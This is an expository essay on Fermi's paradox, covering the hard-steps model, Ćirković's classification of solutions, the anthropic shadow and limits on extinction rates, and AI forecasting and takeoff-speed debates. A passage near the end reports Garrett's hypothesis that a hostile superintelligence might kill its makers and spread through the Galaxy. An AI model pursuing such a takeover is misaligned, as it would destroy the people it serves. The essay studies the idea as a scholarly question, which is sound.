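Critics of Carter's model have to explain why the important steps seem to have happened only once. The most popular candidates for hard steps are the origins of life, of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, of complex cells, of animals and of *Homo sapiens*. Mills and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps between these steps, which average 0.84 billion years, are about as even as the model predicts. But a step can look unique without being improbable. Other lineages may have taken it and died out, or the first to take it may have kept others from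 doing so. A step can also destroy the conditions that made it possible. For example, living things added oxygen to the air, which made conditions unsuitable for life to begin again.

One of their examples is how complex cells acquired photosynthesis, by taking in a photosynthetic bacterium. Biologists widely thought this had happened only once, more than a billion years ago. Then they recognized that an amoeba, *Paulinella chromatophora*, had independently taken in another such bacterium 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, paleontologists would almost certainly have missed this second origin.

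Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and Carter had already answered an earlier version of the oxygen argument in 2007. Photosynthesis produces oxygen, and the air keeps more of it when dead organisms are buried before they decay. Carter therefore suggested that the rise of oxygen was itself a hard step, or the result of one. He also worked out that if the delay had an outside cause, the favourable period would have begun less than a billion years ago and would have about a billion years left. Since we arrived near the middle of it, the formula again gives one or two hard steps.

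Observations of other planets might settle this dispute, though the date humans appeared on Earth cannot. Oxygen-rich air should be common on old planets with life if Mills and colleagues are right, whereas Carter's argument implies that it should be rare. Their proposal supports Ćirković's complaint that Carter ignored changing conditions. It does not support a Galactic phase transition, because each planet would develop on its own schedule and older planets would generally be ahead of Earth.

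### How The Great Silence sorts the solutions

Ćirković's book *The Great Silence* (2018) reviews 36 proposed solutions to Fermi's paradox. It also distinguishes several versions of the paradox, which Likavčan (2025) sets out in *The Grass of the Universe*. The weak version is the question of why there is no trace of aliens in the solar system. The strong version extends the question to everything whose light has had time to reach us. Finding one other civilization would not resolve the strong version, because we would still have to explain the absence of all the others.

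The table shows how Ćirković sorts the solutions, with counts from the list in Broderick's 2019 review of *The Great Silence*.

| Class | What it gives up or adds | Number of solutions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solipsist | Gives up realism, the view that things are broadly as we observe them | 13 | Aliens keep the Earth as a zoo and hide from us |
| Rare Earth | Gives up Copernicanism | 5 | Few planets stay habitable for long |
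| Neocatastrophic | Gives up gradualism | 10 | The phase transition; universal self-destruction |
| Logistic | Adds physical, economic or biological limits on expansion | 8 | Fast colonization is unsustainable |

Reviewers disagree about which assumptions the book attacks. Wright's review *Milan M. Ćirković* (2018) lists naturalism, Copernicanism and realism, the three named in the title of the book's third chapter. CERN Courier's review *The Great Silence* (2018) lists gradualism instead of naturalism. Broderick lists all four and adds non-exclusivity. His list matches the one in Ćirković's 2009 review article and fits the book best, because without gradualism the list would include no assumption that the neocatastrophic class of solutions rejects.

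Ćirković also grades the solutions from A to F. According to Broderick, who finds the grades rather subjective, nine solutions fail and only the "Gaian Window" receives the top grade, an A-minus. This is the idea that only a few Earth-like planets develop the feedback between life and environment that keeps them habitable. It is a rare-Earth solution, although Wright reports that Ćirković considers that class to have lost nearly all credibility. The phase transition ranks lower, despite Ćirković's preference for it.

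### One shared cause or many separate ones

Non-exclusivity, a principle Ćirković takes from the astronomer David Brin, favours solutions that need few independent causes. Ćirković illustrated it in 2009 with nuclear war. One civilization's destruction would not explain the silence, because the others would remain. If every civilization destroys itself soon after inventing nuclear weapons, the silence follows, but only because many separate histories happen to end the same way.

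This test is hard to pass. Suppose that 1,000 civilizations have arisen and that each had a 99% chance of destroying itself before it could spread. If their fates are independent, the chance that none survived is about 1 in 23,000. A single burst that sterilized the whole Galaxy would not require each civilization to destroy itself. This is why Ćirković prefers the phase transition to universal self-destruction. He also prefers it to "deadly probes", self-replicating machines that destroy young civilizations. The probes pass the test too, but astronomers know nothing about such machines, whereas they understand how the rate of natural catastrophes could change over time.

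The comparison depends on whether the causes are independent. Politics on distant planets must be unconnected, but the laws of physics are the same everywhere. If those laws made some devastating weapon easy to build, every civilization would face the same danger even without contact, and self-destruction would be a much stronger explanation by this test.

The phase transition is a weaker explanation if bursts have a short range. At a lethal range of 1 kiloparsec, it would take more than 200 bursts to cover the Galaxy's disk once. The decline in the burst rate would still be a shared cause, but it could not guarantee that every region stayed silent. Ćirković conceded in 2009 that some old habitable sites might escape by chance. He also wrote that nobody had yet found a clearly non-exclusive solution that met all his other requirements.

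### Has the Galaxy been silent?

Wright, who also co-wrote the paper by Mills and colleagues, objects that Ćirković assumes without justification that some ancient civilizations would by now dominate the Milky Way's energy budget, and that we could hardly have failed to notice them. Wright adds two solutions that Ćirković does not rate in the book. One is that Dyson spheres, structures that would capture nearly all of a star's light, are rarely practical. The other is that the Galaxy is not silent and we have hardly begun to listen.

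Ćirković agrees that searches have been inadequate and wants astronomers to look for large engineering works as well as radio messages. His 2009 review contains a partial answer to Wright. Astronomers have surveyed many other galaxies without finding a civilization that uses the energy of a whole galaxy, and activity on that scale would be much harder to overlook than a radio signal. But this evidence also fits Wright's suggestion that nobody builds on that scale. The evidence is also hard to reconcile with the phase transition, since galaxies with different histories should have become safe at different times, some well before ours.

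### Do we live at a special time?

A phase transition would also place us in an unusual period, shortly after the Galaxy became safe for intelligence. This seems to violate Copernicanism, which Ćirković otherwise defends. Ćirković and Balbi (2019), in *Copernicanism and the Typicality in Time*, answer that nobody has a satisfactory definition of a typical time.

For places the idea makes sense. The universe looks much the same everywhere on large scales, so astronomers can average a quantity over a large volume and compare the local value with the result. The corresponding average over time would be

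⟨A⟩ = (1/t) ∫₀ᵗ A(t′) dt′, as t grows without limit

where A is some quantity that changes with time, such as the rate of star formation. In a universe that lasts forever, star formation stops after a finite time, so its average rate is zero. By this standard any period in which stars form is exceptional, whether or not a phase transition took place. Ćirković and Balbi compare calling the present typical to leaving a football match at half-time because the score is typical enough.

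Ćirković and Balbi's answer refutes a general rule that our time must be ordinary. A critic can still ask why we live so close to the transition when the Galaxy's past spans 12 billion years. Ćirković and Balbi allow comparisons within a limited period if we know how conditions changed during it. To answer the critic, Ćirković has to rely on his earlier argument that any independently evolved species would find itself near the transition.

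Ćirković and Balbi say that giving up typicality in time could make much of the discussion of Fermi's paradox moot, which would leave Ćirković's phase transition with less to explain. Carter's argument is largely unaffected, because it assumes typicality only within the Sun's lifetime, and they accept some restricted uses of typicality, including this one.

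## Catastrophic risk and abrupt change in AI

People often judge the danger of a rare disaster by how often it has happened before. Ćirković's criticism of the assumption that rates are constant applies directly to this practice, because a record of few past disasters is a poor guide if the rate has since risen. Such a record can mislead even when the rate has never changed, because nobody can look back on a disaster that would have prevented them from existing. The histories observers see are therefore safer than the average history.

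Suppose a village's records show no flood in 200 years. If loggers cleared the forest upstream last year, the records are no longer a good guide to the risk of a flood, and relying on them is the uniformitarian error. Suppose instead that the forest is intact but floods in the region leave no survivors. Only villages that have escaped flooding then have long records, so those records show no floods however common floods are. Using them to estimate the risk ignores this observation selection effect.

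### The overconfidence parameter

In *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, Ćirković (2007) worked out the selection effect in a small model. He was answering supporters of the rare Earth view, who say that catastrophes struck the Earth often enough to make room for new kinds of complex life but too rarely to wipe it out. They conclude that few other planets can have been so fortunate. Ćirković replied that observers on any planet would find a survivable history behind them, so we cannot infer from our own history what is normal.

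In the model, P is the probability that a catastrophe occurred during some stretch of the past, and Q is the probability that the line leading to humans would survive it. Given that we exist, the probability that the catastrophe happened is

P(catastrophe | we exist) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

The overconfidence parameter η is the true probability, P, divided by this one:

η = (1 − P + PQ) / Q

Ćirković's example is a volcanic eruption on the scale of Toba, which erupted in Sumatra 74,000 years ago. He sets P, the probability of the eruption, at 0.5 per million years and Q, the probability that the human line survives it, at 0.1. Out of 1,000 planets like the Earth, 500 would have the eruption, and the human line would survive it on 50. People would therefore exist on 550 planets, and only 50 of those, about 9%, would have the eruption in their past. The true probability is 50%, so η, the ratio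 of the true probability to the observed one, is 5.5. η is 1 if the human line always survives, and it grows without limit as Q approaches zero.

P and Q are constant in this model, so the effect does not depend on changing rates. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom extended the model to a series of disasters in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), which is their name for the hidden part of history. For example, an asteroid 100 kilometres wide cannot have hit the Earth in the last million years, because we would not be here if one had. The absence of such a crater therefore does not prove that these asteroids are rare.

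The anthropic shadow affects only hazards that could have wiped out our ancestors and whose frequency we know mainly from records on Earth. Astronomers can avoid this bias by counting asteroids through telescopes or watching for gamma-ray bursts in other galaxies. In the 2007 paper, Ćirković points to the nearby star Tau Ceti, which may have about ten times as much cometary and asteroidal material as the Solar System, although it is about twice as old as the Sun. Any Earth-like planet there probably suffers far more impacts than ours. Such evidence also helps prevent the uniformitarian error by showing how much conditions can differ from those on Earth.

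### Does our survival count as evidence?

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts that we could never discover that a past catastrophe had wiped out all life, but denies that this biases risk estimates based on the historical record.

The formula that Ćirković and colleagues use for a series of disasters shows how this can be so. Let α be the probability of a disaster in each of n periods, and β the probability that a disaster is fatal. The probability that observers survive and see k disasters in their past is

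C(n, k) αᵏ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ᵏ (1 − β)ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to place k disasters in n periods. The fatality rate β appears only in the last factor, which does not contain α. For any given β, the record therefore favours each value of α exactly as strongly as it would if every disaster were harmless. The bias appears only if we take our survival for granted and divide by its probability, (1 − αβ)ⁿ.

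Suppose the chance of a disaster in a single period was either 0.5 (the dangerous case) or 0.1 (the safe case), we had a one-in-ten chance of surviving a disaster, and we find no trace of one. If we take our existence for granted, we learn little from this, because survivors would find a clean record 91% of the time in the dangerous case and 99% in the safe one. But we were also more likely to exist in the safe case (91% against 55%). Together, these two pieces of evidence favour the safe case by 1.8 to 1. Someone unaware of the selection effect would get the same answer by comparing the chances of no disaster, 0.9 and 0.5.

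The figure of 5.5 is therefore correct arithmetic, but it compares a probability that the model assumes with the share of survivors who would find the event in their past. It does not measure the error someone would make when estimating an unknown risk.

A defender of the anthropic shadow can reply that our existence is not evidence of safety. In a large enough universe, some planets escape catastrophe however high the danger is, and all observers live on those planets. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) reason this way in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, writing that our survival does not even seem to rule out a typical cosmic neighbourhood being sterilized every 10,000 years. The disagreement is over whether we should reason from the fact that this planet has observers or only from the fact that some planet does.

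Ćirković has not been consistent about whether survival counts as evidence. In a footnote to his 2009 review, he says that more than sixty years of survival since the invention of nuclear weapons gives at least a vague argument against the idea that civilizations quickly destroy themselves. In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Turchin (2022) accepts the anthropic shadow but limits its effect on the Earth's remaining habitable time to a factor of 10 to 100 in most plausible cases. Even if Thomas is right, the uniformitarian error remains, because survival under an old rate of catastrophe does not show what the new rate is.

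### Limits on risk from survival and planet ages

Tegmark and Bostrom look for a limit on the rate of catastrophes that the selection effect cannot distort. Their hardest case is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If such events were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before anything had destroyed their region. The Earth formed late, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. From this they conclude with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes happen less than once per billion years.

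Their limit covers only permanent destruction or sterilization. It does not apply to the bursts in Annis's model, after which evolution starts again.

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use how long humans have already survived to limit how high that rate could be. If the yearly extinction rate is μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 14,000, a species would have about one chance in a million of lasting 200,000 years, so they consider higher rates practically ruled out. Looser standards of proof and longer survival records give lower limits.

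| Limit on the risk | Evidence | Strength | Rate assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sterilizing catastrophe per billion years | The Earth's late formation | 99.9% confidence | Constant |
| 1 in 14,000 per year | 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens* | Higher rates make survival about a million times less likely | Constant |
| 1 in 87,000 per year | 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens* | Higher rates make survival at least ten times less likely | Constant |
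| 1 in 870,000 per year | 2 million years of the genus *Homo* | Higher rates make survival at least ten times less likely | Constant |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested their limits against the selection effect. They supposed that humans must pass some further step, such as language or writing, before they can study their own past. If extinction usually came within 1,000 years, the few who passed the step in time would look back on a history of about 1,000 years. Humanity's 200,000-year history is therefore still evidence against such a high extinction rate. If the step is equally likely to happen at any time, the selection effect raises the limits by less than a factor of two. It seriously weakens them only if the step almost always takes close to 200,000 years, which they consider implausible.

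The assumption of a constant rate matters more here. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show that their method also works for a changing rate, but it then limits only the average rate over the whole period, which can be low even if the rate is much higher at the end.

For this reason, none of these limits covers new technologies, as both papers say. Our ancestors' survival for 200,000 years is not evidence about the risk from weapons they did not have. Applying the same method to nuclear weapons alone, counting from 1945 and using the looser standard, raises the limit from 1 in 87,000 to about 3% a year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues do not make this calculation. The method gives no limit for a technology that does not exist yet.

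Tegmark and Bostrom set an upper limit on one technological risk, which is that particle accelerators could in theory trigger vacuum decay. Cosmic rays cause equivalent collisions in nature at least 1,000 times as often, so the risk from accelerators is below one in a trillion per year. Advanced AI has no natural counterpart that has run for billions of years without disaster. *Anthropic Shadow* lists AI among the risks that humans create, and says that we can generally learn little about these from deep history.

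### The singularity as an answer to Fermi's paradox

In his 2009 review, Ćirković expects the misuse of AI to join nuclear war and biotechnology among the ways a civilization could destroy itself. He considers AI misuse as weak an answer to Fermi's paradox as nuclear war, because it requires many separate civilizations to end the same way.

AI also comes up in Ćirković's discussion of the technological singularity, a hypothetical point after which technology advances too fast for humans to follow. A civilization that passed it might become something we would not recognize as one. Ćirković groups this idea with the neocatastrophic solutions partly because the change might look like a catastrophe from outside, but mainly because it involves "sudden, discrete change, obviously antithetical to gradualism".

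Ćirković classifies the singularity as a possible explanation for the silence but does not forecast one. He doubts the explanation because nobody knows what a singularity would involve or whether it would affect all civilizations alike. In the same review, he also relies on steady technological growth. He cites Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as a reason to expect powerful civilizations elsewhere, and sees no reason why they would escape this trend. He therefore assumes regular growth in alien technology, although he rejects constant rates for natural catastrophes.

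### AI that destroys, hides or changes little

The astronomer Michael Garrett has given two accounts of how AI could keep the Galaxy silent. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, supposes that AI develops faster than the ability to settle other planets, so a civilization faces AI-driven war or a hostile superintelligence while it still lives on only one planet. He puts the lifetime of a communicating civilization at 100 to 200 years. With optimistic values for the other factors, the Drake equation becomes N = 0.01 L, which gives one or two such civilizations in the Galaxy at a time.

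This account's fit with the silence is weak evidence for it. Garrett notes that biologists favour values many orders of magnitude lower for some of the other factors, which would produce silence even without AI. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) argues that a proper treatment of such uncertainties makes it quite likely that we are alone, so the paradox is no reason for pessimism about human survival. A superintelligence that killed its makers might itself spread through the Galaxy. Garrett says machines would be especially well suited to space travel, so the account works only if they perish too.

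In his other account, civilizations survive but become undetectable. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, assumes that a civilization's technology grows exponentially at a rate a, and that we can detect it only between a lower level K_min and an upper level K_max. The time it remains detectable is

τ = (1/a) ln(K_max / K_min)

Garrett sets the ratio of the two levels at a million, which is about 20 doublings, so the detectable period is about 20 times the doubling time. If technology doubles every 100 years, the period lasts 2,000 years. It lasts 500 years if the doubling time is 25 years, 100 years if it is five years, and 20 years or less if superintelligent machines double their technology every year.

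This resembles Ćirković's communication window, but the comparison is an inference, since Garrett takes the idea from Carl Sagan and cites Ćirković on machine civilizations, not on gradualism. Garrett's formula for the number of detectable civilizations is again 0.01 times a length of time in years, so 100 to 200 years gives one or two. The silence therefore fits the early death of civilizations and their long, hidden survival equally well.

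Neither model contains a sudden jump. In *Blink and you'll miss it*, a faster civilization has a higher growth rate. Garrett (2026), in *SETI's blind spot*, states that the formula assumes a constant rate and that a changing rate would require adding up the whole history of growth. He also acknowledges that huge structures or automatic beacons could outlast the detectable period. The model therefore explains the absence of radio signals better than the absence of visitors, which was Hart's concern.

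Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, argues that AI makes the absence of alien visitors harder to explain. Once machines can build and repair themselves in space, sending small probes to other stars becomes cheap and useful, and a single civilization could fill the region within its reach in about 10 million years. Ivliev concludes that probably no old civilization in our part of the Galaxy ever reached that stage.

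Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, takes the opposite view of technology. He expects it to level off everywhere at a stage somewhat beyond our own, with no further leap comparable to electricity. He says the singularity may never happen, and that if it does, it will change the virtual world far more than the physical one. He sees signs of a slowdown in the fading of Moore's law, research suggesting that papers and patents are becoming less disruptive, and a fall in American energy use per person since 1979.

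Corbet suggests that there might be 100,000 civilizations in the Galaxy, none of them able to build on the scale of a star. Each would stop sending probes after exploring about 0.1% of the Galaxy and meeting perhaps 100 others much like itself. He admits that the argument's weakest part is that it requires every civilization to lose interest in this way. He cites Ćirković on the silence and on deadly probes, but does not discuss the critique of gradualism.

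### Constant rates, acceleration and jumps

Ćirković wrote about the singularity as an answer to Fermi's paradox. Applying his critique to forecasts of AI on Earth is an inference, and it supports less than it may seem to.

If an AI system's score on a test rises by 10 points every year, progress runs at a constant rate. If the yearly gain doubles each year, progress accelerates smoothly, and someone who knows the trend can still predict next year's score. A discontinuity is a gain far larger than even the accelerating trend would lead someone to expect. Evidence against a constant rate is consistent with acceleration, a discontinuity or Corbet's slowdown.

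In Annis's phase transition model, the burst rate falls smoothly, yet civilizations appear rather suddenly once the gaps between bursts are long enough. Similarly, AI could improve smoothly and still have abrupt effects when it crossed some threshold, such as the ability to do AI research without human help. People may therefore agree that AI will improve smoothly but disagree about whether its effects will be sudden.

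In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), the research group AI Impacts looked for discontinuities in the history of technology. It measured each jump by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to make the same progress. Ten events clearly produced more than a century of progress at once, including the first nuclear weapons, measured by explosive power per unit of weight. Another 53 events produced smaller or less certain jumps.

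These counts show that large discontinuities happen, but they do not give the probability of one in AI, partly because the group included cases that people had suggested as likely jumps. Any forecast based on the counts also assumes that jumps will remain about as common as in the past, which is the kind of assumption Ćirković criticizes.

Paul Christiano argued for continuous progress in the essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Before anyone builds an AI system that transforms the economy, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that is already very useful. Christiano therefore expected the world economy to double over four years before it first doubles in a single year. That growth would be far faster than any in history but still continuous.

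The philosopher David Thorstad also rejects rapid acceleration in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He argues that the prediction that self-improving machines will soon far exceed human intelligence relies on implausible assumptions about growth. Garrett, by contrast, holds that AI speeds up every other technology and could improve itself at an unprecedented rate.

AI has recently made rapid progress in mathematics, which is evidence against a general slowdown of the kind Corbet describes. But fast progress does not imply a discontinuity. Smooth acceleration could bring AI past human experts within a few years, and a discontinuity could still follow decades of slow progress.
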